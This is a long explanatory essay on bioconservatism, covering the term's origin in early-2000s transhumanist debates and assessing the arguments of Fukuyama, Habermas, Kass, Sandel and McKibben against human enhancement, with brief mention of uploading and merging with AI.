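# Bioconservatism and its case against posthuman enhancement, uploading and merging with AI

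## What bioconservatism is and where the name came from

Bioconservatism is opposition to using technology to change human nature. Bioconservatives object mainly to cloning, to parents choosing their children's genes, to drugs that push mood or memory beyond the normal range, and to attempts to defeat ageing. Some are religious conservatives and others are left-wing environmentalists, so the "conservative" in the name has little to do with how they vote. The name dates from the early 2000s, when bioconservatives were arguing with supporters of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits.

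Five authors supply most of the arguments. Leon Kass, an American physician and biochemist turned philosopher, thinks that ageing, need and effort are part of what makes a human life worth living. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears for the shared human nature on which he thinks equal rights depend. The Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel objects less to what parents might do to their children's genes than to the wish for mastery behind it. The environmentalist Bill McKibben holds that human beings do not need an upgrade. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that people whose genetic make-up had been decided by someone else might no longer feel like the sole authors of their own lives.

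### The terms of the dispute

Most bioconservatives accept medicine, so they rely on a distinction between therapy, which treats disease or disability, and enhancement, which raises capacities above normal. Giving growth hormone to a child whose pituitary gland makes too little is therapy, while giving it to a healthy child with short parents is enhancement. The line is not sharp. A vaccine gives a healthy body a resistance it never had, and Kass himself concedes that "normal" is hard to define when one baby has perfect pitch and another is deaf.

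Transhumanists see no moral importance in the line. Suuronen (2024), in *What is Bioconservatism?*, says the biologist Julian Huxley was one of the first to use the word "transhumanism". In a 1957 essay, Huxley used it for the belief that humanity could transcend itself with "man remaining man". Later transhumanists dropped that condition. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, looks forward to posthumans, beings with far greater capacities than anyone alive, who might be our descendants or ourselves after enough alterations. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, imagines that they would stay healthy indefinitely, control their own emotions and perhaps have senses that nobody has now.

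Some proposed routes to the posthuman rely on computers rather than biology. Uploading would copy or transfer a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Merger would join a living human mind to AI, for example through brain implants. In AI succession, AI would replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence, an outcome that successionists welcome. People were already discussing uploading and merger when the debate began. Erik Baard reported in *Cyborg Liberation Front* (2003), a Village Voice article on the Association's conference at Yale, that many of the 160 people there hoped to become immortal by uploading. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told Baard that neural implants for Parkinson's disease were already starting to blur the boundary between human and machine.

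Bioconservatism covers uploading and merging with AI by definition, because both would change a human being. AI succession could happen without changing anyone's genes or neurons, so an objection to altering human nature does not apply to it without a further premise.

### Kass's Council, 2001 to 2004

Cloning brought the issue into politics. Dolly the cloned sheep became famous in 1997, and biologists isolated human embryonic stem cells the next year. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on these cells and named Kass to head a new President's Council on Bioethics, which could advise and publish but not regulate.

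Kass wanted the Council to address more than stem cells. At its January 2002 meeting, according to National Journal's *Changing the Cloning Debate* (2002), he wanted a debate that would go beyond the division over abortion. Opponents of abortion object to destroying embryos, but the question of whether to make people stronger, happier or longer-lived arises even if no embryo is destroyed. In July 2002 a majority of the Council recommended a ban on cloning to produce children and a moratorium on cloning embryos for research. The Council's October 2003 report, *Beyond Therapy*, turned to healthy people's desire to use biotechnology for better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls.

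Habermas published *The Future of Human Nature* in German in 2001. Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* followed in 2002, McKibben's *Enough* in 2003, and Sandel's essay "The Case Against Perfection" in 2004. Also in 2004, the journal Foreign Policy asked several thinkers for the world's most dangerous ideas, and Fukuyama, according to Utne's *Humanity*, nominated transhumanism.

Fukuyama and Sandel both sat on the Council, so three of the five main authors served on the same government committee. James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut and secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, wrote in November 2004 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that the Council was full of conservative intellectuals, and called *Beyond Therapy* a "bioconservative tome". Kass had denied earlier that year that the Council played politics with science. Hughes was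 right about the chairman and several of his colleagues, but his description does not fit Sandel well, who criticizes free markets.

### From "bio-Luddite" to "bioconservative"

Hughes had been using the word for three years by then. The earliest known uses come from a transhumanist mailing list on 24 November 2001. Hughes (2001), in *Declare war on Leon Kass, not each other*, urged the list to worry about the progress of "radical bioconservativism" under Bush. Anders Sandberg, a fellow transhumanist, replied within six hours. Sandberg (2001) wrote of "bioconservatives" and set "our 'bioradicalism'" against them, because he thought any compromise would favor the conservative side as long as the public argument ran only between bioconservatives and moderately liberal bioethicists. In mid-December he mentioned "bioconservatives like Leon Kass" as if everyone knew the term. Neither man explained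 the word or presented it as new. One of them may have coined it, or both may have picked it up elsewhere.

The name "bioconservative" did not replace its rivals at once. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, which is dated December 2002 but describes a 2003 conference, Hughes (2002) calls his opponents "bio-Luddites or bio-fundamentalists" and uses "bio-conservatives" only once. Baard's article applies "bio-Luddite" to Kass, Fukuyama and McKibben, and in it Hughes counts the Unabomber, who killed people with letter bombs, as an extreme member of the same camp. Hughes's 2004 book, *Citizen Cyborg*, still rebuts the "left-wing bioluddite error", a phrase that the libertarian reviewer in Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway* quotes with approval.

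Dale Carrico, then a doctoral student in rhetoric at Berkeley, objected in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* (2004) that "luddite" insults people who rely on modern medicine and are grateful for it. Carrico also thought the word disrespectful to the historical Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed the machines that threatened their living, and offered "bioconservatism" as a broader and fairer term. In October 2004, Carrico's blog post *The Emerging Techno-Ethical Terrain* defined it as "strong or even total opposition" to altering people, whether by changing their genes, fitting them with prostheses or reworking their minds. By December, Carrico had dropped "total" and added a general hesitancy about technological development. In both versions, the bioconservative may start from right-wing religion or left-wing environmentalism, and defends "the natural" as a moral category.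 Habermas does not fit the last part of this definition because, as Suuronen points out, he expressly denies that his argument depends on anyone crossing a natural boundary.

Bostrom's 2005 paper in the journal *Bioethics* brought the word to an academic audience and narrowed its meaning. He describes bioconservatives as "generally opposed to the use of technology to modify human nature", which leaves out hesitancy about technology in general. Bostrom also describes them as arguing for broad and even global bans, but the definition is better without this, because a person can think an enhancement regrettable and still not want to outlaw it.

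### Hughes's third axis

Hughes wanted a name for opponents of human enhancement because he thought they formed one end of a new political spectrum. In his account, two axes organised the politics of industrial countries in the twentieth century. People divided on the economic axis over the welfare state, unions, taxes and regulation, and on the cultural axis over nationalism, religion, women's equality and sexual freedom. Someone's view of unions was a much better guide to their view of taxes than to their view of gay rights. Hughes calls the four combinations of positions social democrats, libertarians, populists and the New Right (*Technoprogressive Biopolitics of Human Enhancement*, 2009). Biotechnology adds a third axis, biopolitics, which divides each group in two. A social democrat, for example, may want enhancement provided by the national health service or banned.

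*The Next Digital Divide* (Ford, 2005) mistakenly credits Hughes with coining "biopolitics". The French philosopher Michel Foucault was lecturing on biopolitics in the 1970s, though he meant the state's management of populations.

Hughes thinks a dispute about moral status underlies the new axis. A being has moral status if it has a claim to have its interests and rights respected for its own sake. Transhumanists take the personhood view, which bases moral status on capacities such as sentience and self-awareness rather than on species. Hughes writes that their opponents tie rights to human DNA and a beating heart, which may describe parts of the anti-abortion movement but does not describe Habermas or Sandel.

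Some of the alliances were odd. When the US House of Representatives voted on human cloning, the socialist Bernie Sanders and the conservative Republican whip Tom DeLay both backed a strong ban, as the Center for Genetics and Society noted approvingly. A profile of Kass by the journalist Chris Mooney, which Hughes had forwarded to the mailing list, describes a subtler case. In July 2001 Bush wanted to hear a range of views on stem cells, and Kass picked the bioethicist Daniel Callahan as his counterpart. The press approved because Callahan was a Democrat, but Callahan told Mooney that he opposed embryonic stem cell research even more strenuously than Kass did. Later the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno divided the debate into much the same camps as Hughes had, and a review in Reason describes one of them as an uneasy "bioconservative" alliance of neoconservatives and egalitarian left-wingers.

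The biopolitical axis explains some surprising coalitions in Washington, but these are not enough to establish it, and so far it explains little about voters. The Center for Genetics and Society itself granted that most opponents of cloning were conservatives who also opposed abortion, so the old cultural axis would have predicted most of the votes. Hughes emphasises a 2002 petition on embryo cloning for which the activist Jeremy Rifkin collected the signatures of more than a hundred bioethicists and progressives. But he also reports that many signers had no idea they were endorsing a bill to make the research a crime, which weakens the example. Carrico makes a more basic objection. An axis requires people's views on different issues to be related, and Carrico denies that a person's attitude to reproductive cloning is a reliable guide to their attitude to automation, nanotechnology or AI.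 Hughes does call the spectrum "still emerging", and compares it to socialism in 1864, when Marx helped found the International Workingmen's Association and the mass parties had not yet formed. More than twenty years on, no major party has organised itself around biopolitics.

Hughes also had a programme, which he called democratic transhumanism. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) describes the movement's usual politics as militant libertarianism, which he thought left the public to choose between an unregulated market and a ban. He wanted the state to require proof that an enhancement was safe before anyone used it, and to pay for it through national health insurance so that the rich could not buy their children a biological advantage. The state would also guard against catastrophic uses of nanotechnology and AI and protect posthumans from persecution. *Citizen Cyborg* presented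 the programme to social democrats, moderates and Greens. Hughes recalled in an interview for the IEET that its supporters later settled on the name "technoprogressive".

Reason's reviewer accused Hughes of "fetishizing democratic decision-making", and libertarians do have reason to worry, since a majority that can license an enhancement can also forbid it. Bioconservatives are unsatisfied for a different reason. Testing and insurance would solve the problems of danger and unequal access in designing children, but Kass and Sandel think something would be wrong even with safe enhancements that everyone could afford. Carrico observes that reasonable members of both camps oppose unsafe and unfair technology, so safety and fairness cannot be what divides them.

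### Who counts as a bioconservative

Bostrom names six bioconservatives: Kass, Fukuyama, McKibben, Rifkin, the writer Wesley Smith, and the Boston University bioethicist George Annas, who fears war between humans and posthumans. He doesn't list Sandel or Habermas, although he quotes and answers Habermas later in the paper. Bostrom admits that his division into two camps is crude, and that even among the six, Kass's unease seems religious and Fukuyama's secular.

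The people who first spread the term "bioconservative" used it for their opponents. Ford lists "bioconservatives," "left luddites" and "technophobes" among the names transhumanists gave to liberals who distrusted technology. Calling McKibben, a left-wing environmentalist, "conservative" is hardly neutral, and it invites readers to group him with the Bush administration.

Habermas was willing to be called a bioconservative, though that does not commit the others to the label. In 2011, replying to a comment by the philosopher Ian Hacking, he said that nobody could conceivably call him conservative in a political sense but that he would "happily" accept "bioconservative". Suuronen takes the remark from Stefan Müller-Doohm's biography of him. When Habermas died in March 2026, aged 96, the European Institute of Bioethics honoured him as "a prophetic voice".

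The label also covers thinkers with very different views. Suuronen separates two kinds of bioconservative. Fukuyama defends human nature itself, which he defines as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and arise from genes. Habermas, and before him the political theorist Hannah Arendt, defend the conditions under which people can live together as free equals. Suuronen counts Arendt as a bioconservative even though she wrote that the human being has no "nature" at all. Fukuyama and Arendt would both resist a project to redesign humanity, but they share so little else that refuting one would not refute the other.

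## Fukuyama and Habermas on human nature, equality and freedom

Fukuyama and Habermas both fear that enhancement would damage equality among citizens. Fukuyama thinks it would do so by changing human nature, while Habermas thinks it would do so by changing how people relate to one another.

### Fukuyama and Factor X

Fukuyama's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have equal rights because they share a human essence.
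2. That essence has a biological basis.
3. Enhancement would alter the essence in those who receive it.
4. So enhancement endangers equal rights.

He reaches the first premise by elimination. Rights could come from God, from nature, or from law and custom. According to the podcast host Joseph Walker's *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*, Fukuyama sets God aside because people cannot agree about religion. He also rejects law and custom, because they differ between countries and so cannot yield universal rights. That leaves nature, so he needs something natural that every human being has.

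Fukuyama uses the name Factor X for whatever people still have in common once we disregard their race, sex, wealth and talents. He refuses to identify it with reason, language, moral choice, consciousness or any other single capacity. In a passage that Walker quotes, he describes it as "all of these qualities coming together in a human whole". He thinks the emotions matter at least as much as reason, because fears and desires give people purposes.

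The second premise follows from Fukuyama's definition of human nature, which includes only traits that come from genes. Babies cannot yet reason or choose, but they count because they have the genes to grow into whole human beings.

For the third premise, Fukuyama (2002), in a talk on *Our Posthuman Future*, cited Thomas Jefferson, who wrote near the end of his life that nature had not made some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. Fukuyama argued that genetic engineering could create that division. Musicians would give their children more musical ability, and athletes would give theirs more athletic ability. Elites would use the technology first, and in time humanity might almost split into species.

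Fukuyama never quite addresses a problem with the third premise. In *Transhumanism*, his essay for Foreign Policy, Fukuyama (2004) wrote that the human essence "dwarfs manifest differences in skin color, beauty, and even intelligence". If it dwarfs the difference between a dull person and a genius, it should also dwarf the difference that some extra musical ability would make. An enhanced violinist still speaks, reasons, loves and fears, so by Fukuyama's own account she has all of Factor X. The third premise is therefore false for enhancements of this size.

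*Transhumanism*, Bostrom's (2004) reply to the Foreign Policy essay, also disputes the first premise. If a visitor from outer space had consciousness and moral agency like ours, nobody should deny her moral status because she lacks a human essence. Bostrom accepts basing moral status on an essence only if the essence is defined very broadly, for example as the capacity for moral agency. But a longer life or a better memory does not take that capacity away.

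In his talk, Fukuyama said that the principle of equality rests on an "empirical observation" that people around the world are not very different. His argument is stronger if we read this as a claim about what persuades people to grant rights, rather than what justifies them. Americans in 1776 denied political rights to women and Black people because they falsely believed these groups lacked the necessary intelligence or emotions, and rights spread as fewer people believed this. If some people really were born with large advantages, the old excuse for denying rights to others would have a basis in fact.

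Bostrom answers that the amount of moral recognition in a society is not fixed. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white peoples, and he sees no sign that including one group requires demoting another. He would include posthumans too. But on Fukuyama's account, each group was included when the others realised that it was not different after all, so the precedents do not show what happens when a group really is different. Bostrom's better evidence is that peaceful societies already include many people with greatly diminished mental capacities. These people have rights, but the law often lets a guardian decide for them, which is not a reassuring model for how posthumans might treat unenhanced humans. The first premise fails as a theory of what justifies equal rights, but it could still be right about what might weaken them.

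Fukuyama often makes his case in terms of human dignity. Bostrom points out that "dignity" can mean either moral status or excellence, the quality of being noble or worthy. He thinks posthumans could have dignity in both senses. People already differ widely in excellence, and he sees no reason why posthumans should not have more of it than we do.

The political theorist Charles Rubin disputes the claim about excellence. In The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), a response to a later Bostrom essay, he borrows from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai the idea that dignity shows in how we come to terms with things we did not choose. Beings with complete power over themselves would have nothing to come to terms with. This is a good objection to omnipotence, but a posthuman who lives for a thousand years would still lose friends, fail at things and have to live with other posthumans.

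### The personhood view and its rivals

Bostrom's example of a visitor from space supports the personhood view. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) defends the same view with the example of a burning building. The philosopher Bernard Williams had remarked that when we hear of human beings trapped in a fire, we mobilise to save them, and that their being human is reason enough. Pugh and his co-authors suppose that the human beings inside are permanently unconscious, which makes the case for an all-out rescue look much weaker. They conclude that we valued persons all along, meaning beings with capacities such as autonomy and self-consciousness, and that we assumed the human beings in the fire were persons because humans usually are.

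A bioconservative can reply that these capacities, unlike being human, come in degrees. If rights come from reason and self-awareness, somebody with far more of both might seem to deserve more rights, and an infant fewer. Fukuyama credits Nietzsche with seeing this, and writes that once there is a continuum between human and nonhuman, there is also one within humanity, which allows hierarchy to return.

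The philosopher Allen Buchanan, a leading critic of arguments from human nature, answers that moral status has a threshold. Anyone who can respond to reasons and act on them has crossed it, and greater intelligence brings no further status, just as a well-informed voter still gets only one vote. On this account, people can have equal rights without sharing a nature, as long as they all meet the threshold. Ordinary humans would keep their rights among posthumans because they would be as far above the threshold as they are now.

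I think Buchanan's answer defeats the charge that the personhood view leads to hierarchy by its own logic. Infants remain a difficulty, because they are below the threshold for personhood and need protection on some other ground. Fukuyama's view handles most infants better, since they have the genes to become whole human beings. But it has trouble with a child whose genetic condition means she will never speak or reason, the sort of person a defender of human dignity wants to protect.

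Pugh and colleagues offer bioconservatives a fallback argument that does not require human nature to be better than anything else. Most people think it is permissible to favour their own family, and many think the same about their country. The philosopher Thomas Hurka justifies such loyalty by a shared history and the good it has produced, so his account does not justify a former SS man's loyalty to his old comrades. Humanity also has a shared history, which has produced science and art. So if you could save either a human or a benevolent alien from a fire, it might be permissible to choose the human.

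This kind of partiality is weaker than the respect we owe to all persons, so it could not justify denying a posthuman her rights, but it could justify choosing not to become posthuman, even if an impartial judge would call the change an improvement. It applies only to changes drastic enough to break with our common history. Pugh and colleagues suggest that longer lives might even help preserve what we value in being human.

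### The linked-traits warning

Another of Fukuyama's arguments would hold even if there were no Factor X. He writes in the Foreign Policy essay that our good characteristics depend on our bad ones. If we were never violent we could not defend ourselves, if we had no feelings of exclusivity we would not be loyal to those close to us, and if we never felt jealousy we would never feel love. Changing one important trait therefore means changing a whole package of traits, and nobody can foresee the result. Early in *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama imagines a critic who asks why we should keep emotions that are accidents of evolution. His warning about linked traits is a fair answer, because traits can be accidental and still depend on one another.

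Some beneficial and harmful traits do share a genetic cause. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, and two copies cause a serious disease. The link between jealousy and love is much less certain. Some people are hardly jealous at all and still seem to love their spouses, so Fukuyama's claim that without jealousy we would never feel love is too strong. Researchers could study people who feel little jealousy before anyone edited a gene.

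The warning also applies to treatments Fukuyama supports. In his talk he welcomed replacing the genes behind cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease, and even genes that raise the risk of diabetes or breast cancer, although every later generation would inherit the change. A gene's side effects do not depend on whether the doctor meant to cure or to enhance. Fukuyama could rightly say that a child facing Huntington's has much less to lose from an unknown side effect than a healthy child does. That justifies demanding much stronger evidence of safety for enhancements than for cures, but it does not justify ruling enhancements out permanently.

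### The prediction of war

Annas, Andrews and Isasi, three lawyers based in the United States, extend the fear of inequality to a fear of genocide. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), they argue that human rights depend on our all belonging to one species. In a passage Bostrom quotes, they predict that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the posthumans first. Because fear would give each side a reason to attack the other, they call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

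"Protecting the Endangered Human" proposes a treaty that would require countries to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or with one that carries a deliberate, inheritable genetic change. The draft has no exception for preventing disease, and no country could sign with reservations. It would therefore forbid the inheritable cures that Fukuyama welcomes.

Bostrom doubts that there would be two sides, because people would adopt different enhancements to different degrees, producing a continuum of modified people that overlapped with the unmodified. He also denies that peace depends on equal abilities. The tallest ninety per cent of the population could in principle enslave the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions stop people from forming such coalitions.

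The height example is too easy, because being tall gives nobody much power over courts or armies, whereas being far more intelligent might. The continuum is also a guess about how enhancement would spread. If enhancement were very expensive for a generation and enhanced people married one another, a gap could open between them and everyone else. Bostrom himself makes an exception for a being powerful enough to take over the planet, and says its creator would have to make sure it was humane. Nicholas Agar later built a more careful case around radically enhanced beings.

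Still, Annas and colleagues call the potential for genocide "predictable", not just possible, and the history of slavery does not support this. Slave-owners enslaved people who differed from them in no important way, and politics and war ended legal slavery without any change in human biology. The danger is a good reason to watch who is enhanced and to protect those who are not, but it does not justify stopping a couple from sparing their child Huntington's disease.

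### Habermas on authorship and symmetry

Sandel criticises the parents' wish for mastery, while Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, focuses on the child. He worries that a young person who learns that somebody else chose some of her traits before she was born may no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, because another person's intention is built into her body. He also worries that she can never be an equal to the person who designed her, since the product cannot "draw up a design for its designer".

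A girl might learn at fifteen that her parents had used genetic selection to give her musical talent. If she loves the cello, Habermas sees no harm, because she has made her parents' aim her own, as a child might who happily enters the family trade. If she wants to be a runner instead, nobody is forcing her to play, but Habermas thinks she cannot answer back. Had her parents merely nagged her to practise, she could have argued, refused, and later worked out why they had pushed so hard. They made the genetic choice before she existed to argue with them. She can also ask why, if they were choosing, they did not give her a runner's lungs.

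Habermas permits intervention on an embryo to prevent serious disease, because a doctor can presume that the future patient would consent. People who disagree about nearly everything else agree that they would want to avoid extreme suffering. Parents who intervene to make their child a musician, by contrast, are acting only on their own preferences.

The most common reply to Habermas is that no child chooses her genes. Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked him why it should matter whether a person's genes came from chance or from a designer. Bostrom adds that a girl whose parents chose her genes has as much choice over her life as one who got them by luck, and perhaps more if the changes gave her wider abilities. This would settle a complaint about the child having fewer options, but Habermas's complaint is about whose intention she has to live with. Bad luck can be disappointing, but there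 is nobody to hold responsible for it. This part of his argument holds up, though it creates a problem that he partly acknowledges. Once parents can choose, leaving things to chance is also a choice, and an unmodified child can blame them for it.

Early training is a harder case for Habermas. A child whose parents drill her on the violin from the age of four is also too young to refuse, and the effects may be just as permanent. He accepts the comparison and says such training is open to the same criticism. That is consistent, but it means the wrong is not specific to genetic intervention, and hardly anyone wants to ban violin lessons. Bostrom's parody raises the same problem. If playing Mozart to pregnant women improved their children's musical talent, nobody would forbid it on the ground that a child might one day feel programmed.

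The presumption of consent may also allow more than Habermas intends. He counts strengthening the immune system and prolonging life as compatible with the aims of medicine, although both could take a child beyond the normal range. If we can presume that she would want a stronger immune system, it is hard to see why we cannot presume that she would want a somewhat better memory. Habermas says that a good memory can be a curse if it leaves a person unable to forget, and that parents cannot know how high intelligence will affect a child's character or her relations with envious classmates. But he says much the same about health, and even suggests that a mild handicap might be an advantage. His argument is strongest against parents who pick a particular talent with a particular career in mind, and weak against enhancing general abilities that would be useful in almost any life.

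As for symmetry, Habermas grants that other people might treat a designed child as a full equal, and that her designer would not have violated her rights. He fears that she would think less of herself. That is partly a psychological question, and there are no designed adults to study yet. Bostrom notes that people in the 1970s were entirely wrong to predict severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation. Those children's parents were not choosing talents, so the precedent is only suggestive. Habermas himself wonders why people should not get used to the idea and say "so what?"

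Habermas bases this argument on how we want to understand ourselves as a species, and he expects people to go on disagreeing about that. He acknowledges that the argument does not show that designing a child breaks a moral rule.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pressed Habermas on the conditions his example depends on: somebody else must have made the change, and the child must know about it, still be recognisably the same person, and reject it. Habermas replied that hiding the truth from her would only add deception to the original wrong. But he conceded that his objection would lapse if she could painlessly undo the change. It would also lapse if she had chosen the change herself, which he said would be little different from cosmetic surgery.

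## Kass, Sandel and McKibben on limits, gifts and meaning

Habermas's objection does not apply to adults who choose their own changes, but Kass thinks they may still be making a mistake. Kass, Sandel and McKibben all think enhancement can be wrong even when it is safe, fair and freely chosen. McKibben bases his case on freedom more than the other two do, because he thinks engineered children would lose it.

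### Kass on mastery, means and ends

Kass (2003) began his lecture "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls" by rejecting the usual ways of arguing against enhancement. He found the line between therapy and enhancement inadequate. If doctors gave growth hormone to everyone of below-average height, the average would rise, and people who used to be average could ask for the hormone too. A treatment that kept sixty-year-old men in professional ice hockey might only restore a natural capacity but still be a doubtful use of medicine.

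Kass also sets aside three common objections to enhancement, which concern safety, fairness and coercion. Enhancement may be dangerous, but so may cures, and free people accept risks for things they want. It may give some people an unfair advantage, but Kass would mind if a woman loved him only because she was high on "erotogenin", an imaginary drug that mimics falling in love, even though nobody would be competing. He finds unequal access harder to dismiss while millions lack basic medicine, but he thinks it odd to call something dehumanising and then complain that the poor will not get any. Coercion is closer to what worries him, because once most children take a memory drug, parents who refuse it may look neglectful. But none of these objections helps an adult under no pressure decide whether to take a safe drug.

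Kass begins his case by criticizing the attitude of mastery. He argues that people who can alter their nature without knowing what is worth wanting are not really its masters, since their goals come from whatever impulses nature happened to give them. This is a good reason for modesty but a weaker reason to abstain from enhancement, because people also choose careers and spouses without knowing for certain what is worth wanting.

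Kass also objects to the means of enhancement when a drug cuts the link between what a person does and how she changes. A woman who makes herself speak in public can see why her fear shrinks. If a pill removes the fear, she feels the effect but has done nothing that explains it. Similarly, a person can own a calculator without knowing arithmetic, and Kass doubts that a brain chip loaded with a physics textbook would give her knowledge of physics. He does not mind that drugs are artificial, because people have used artificial means since the needle and the fig leaf.

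Kass allows large exceptions. A drug that steadies a neurosurgeon's hand is not the source of her skill, and a student who stays alert on Ritalin still does the learning. These exceptions cover much of what people want from cognitive enhancement, because someone with a better memory would still have to study. His argument works better against drugs that supply a feeling without its usual reason. But some people are born cheerful, and they understand the cause of their good mood no better than someone on Prozac does.

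Kass's argument depends mostly on the ends of enhancement. He thinks that a person who sees a murder should remember it as horrible, and that no music lover would accept a pill that gave the pleasure of Mozart without the music. Both examples are convincing, but they concern feelings that no longer fit the facts. They don't count against relieving a sadness that has no cause or a memory that cripples someone, and Kass admits that shame and traumatic memories can be crippling.

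Kass asks us to imagine everyone keeping the body of a thirty-year-old and then dying suddenly. He argues that sons would never overtake their fathers in strength, and the old would have no reason to make way for the young. Kass thinks a good life has three stages, each about a generation long. People first grow up, then flourish and raise their replacements, and finally savour life while helping their descendants. He quotes Montaigne, who noticed that sickness made him cling to life less. Kass also argues that people take life seriously because it ends, and that a society bent on living longer would become hostile to children.

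Much of Kass's argument concerns the shape of a life rather than its length. If ageing slowed evenly, so that people reached middle age at eighty and old age at a hundred and thirty, they would still decline gradually, sons would still overtake their fathers, and everyone would still know they were going to die. Kass's point about making way for the young is stronger, because a professor or a dictator who stayed vigorous for an extra fifty years could block younger people throughout that time. Compulsory retirement would help with professors but not with dictators.

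Kass has also predicted that complete technical mastery of human nature would turn man into "a contented cow", citing Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that Huxley's characters are not enhanced. Their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose.

### What disgust can show

In "The Wisdom of Repugnance", his 1997 essay against human cloning, Kass makes a separate argument that does not depend on any account of the good life. He asks whether anyone can fully explain in an argument the horror of father-daughter incest, even with consent, or of eating human flesh, in a passage that Roache and Clarke quote at length in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*. He argues that our revulsion at these acts is not suspect just because we cannot fully justify it. He thinks we may likewise be detecting something wrong when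 we feel revulsion at cloning, even if we cannot say why.

Roache and Clarke agree that moral intuitions are evidence, and note that philosophers use them routinely. But they think intuitions are least reliable when people struggle to put them into words and when the situation is unfamiliar. Both are true of enhancement, and Kass himself says that his disquiet is hard to express. People can also feel disgust where the reason it evolved doesn't apply. Revulsion at incest plausibly evolved to prevent inbreeding, yet people feel it even when the couple cannot conceive.

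They also suspect that people overestimate the danger because *Brave New World* comes to mind so easily. Their Google search for the title in June 2007 returned about 21 million results. That shows how familiar the phrase is, but not that it has misled anyone about enhancement.

Kass's examples don't support his argument as well as he needs. His list also includes rape and murder, but we can explain why those are wrong without appealing to disgust. Disgust at interracial marriage was once common too, and it had no such independent support. Kass is right that people can get used to terrible things, so a disgust that fades was not necessarily mistaken. Roache and Clarke would change his slogan to "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance", which seems about right. Disgust is a reason to look for an objection, but it should count for less if years of looking turn up nothing.

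### Sandel on giftedness

In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) offers an explanation for the unease about enhancement. The essay grew out of a paper for Kass's Council and became a book in 2007. Like Habermas's critics, Sandel points out that no child chooses her genes. He also argues that a concern for autonomy cannot explain why we worry about adults who alter their own muscles. He rejects the objection that enhancement is unfair in sport, because some athletes have always had better genes than others.

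Sandel objects to a drive to mastery, which he calls "hyperagency". He argues that people who want to remake nature to suit their desires lose sight of giftedness, the fact that our talents and our children's traits are not wholly our own doing. He compares two baseball players, Pete Rose, who succeeded through grit, and Joe DiMaggio, who made the game look effortless. We admire DiMaggio as well as Rose, so effort can't be all we admire. Nor does anyone think a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves a bigger contract. Sandel concludes that sport must be partly about displaying natural gifts.

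Sandel argues that parents learn to see life as a gift because they do not choose their children. He calls this attitude "openness to the unbidden", a phrase from the theologian William F. May. He thinks parents should also help their children improve, but that many already overdo it with private tutors and relentless sports training. He accepts that genetic enhancement is similar in spirit to this kind of parenting, and concludes that both are wrong.

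If we lost our sense of giftedness, he expects three things to change:

- **Humility.** Parents who could specify a child's traits would no longer have to live with what they did not choose.
- **Responsibility.** A coach who now blames a player for standing in the wrong place could blame him for being too short. In some teams, players already criticise colleagues who take the field without amphetamines for "playing naked".
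- **Solidarity.** The successful owe something to others because their talents are partly luck. If they came to see their talents as achievements, they would feel less obligation to share.

Kass found a gap in Sandel's Council paper. Smallpox and Alzheimer's disease are also given to us, so we cannot use gratitude to decide which gifts to keep. Sandel answers that medicine honours nature by letting a child's natural capacities flourish, but this relies on the distinction between healing and enhancing, which Kass had found inadequate. Kass proposes instead that we respect the particular gift of human nature. Bostrom replies that nature's gifts are "sometimes poisoned", and that human nature includes a susceptibility to murder, rape and racism as well as to disease. Kass could reply that he means only the good parts, but then we should keep those parts because they are good, and it no longer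 matters that they were given.

Roache and Clarke add that a gift seems to need a giver. Sandel notes that we speak of a musician's gift without assuming that it came from God, and he leaves the deeper question open. In that everyday sense, calling a talent a gift means only that its owner did not produce it. This is true and supports some humility, but it is no reason to leave the talent unchanged.

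The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Sandel in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2005. Kamm doubts that people who enhance must be seeking mastery, because parents may simply want their daughter to have a good memory and use whatever means will give her one. Kamm also argues that even if the desire for mastery is a bad trait, acting on it need not be wrong. A surgeon who operates out of vanity still does the right thing by saving the patient. Sandel could answer that he is asking what kind of people we should be, not which acts to forbid. That question is reasonable, but it gives him little reason to object to parents who want the same enhancement without seeking mastery.

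Sandel's prediction that enhancement would erode solidarity has a different weakness. A woman whose parents chose her talents did no more to earn them than a woman who got hers by luck, so she has just as much reason to share what they bring her. Sandel's argument fits adults who enhance themselves better than it fits designed children. A review on the blog Crooked Timber, also called *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), suggests how he could repair it. In most rich countries with legal abortion, having a child with Down syndrome is now usually a matter of choice, if only the choice to skip a test. People may therefore treat a child's disability as the parents' responsibility and be less willing to help. This version is more plausible, though a government can require people to contribute whatever they think of one another. In Sandel's own example, he fears that healthy people would leave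 an insurance pool once they learned their future from genetic tests, but they could not leave a compulsory pool.

### McKibben's marathon

McKibben thinks engineering would spoil achievement for the achiever. In *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy*, McKibben (2003) described running the Ottawa marathon at forty-one. He had trained for months to finish in three hours and twenty minutes, which was about the best he could hope for and would qualify him for the Boston marathon. By mile 23 his training had worked, but it was not enough by itself to get him to the finish, and the race was becoming a test of will. He ran to find out what he could do. A runner whose parents had bought her better lungs might suffer just as much at mile 23, but on McKibben's view she could not tell how much of the result was hers.

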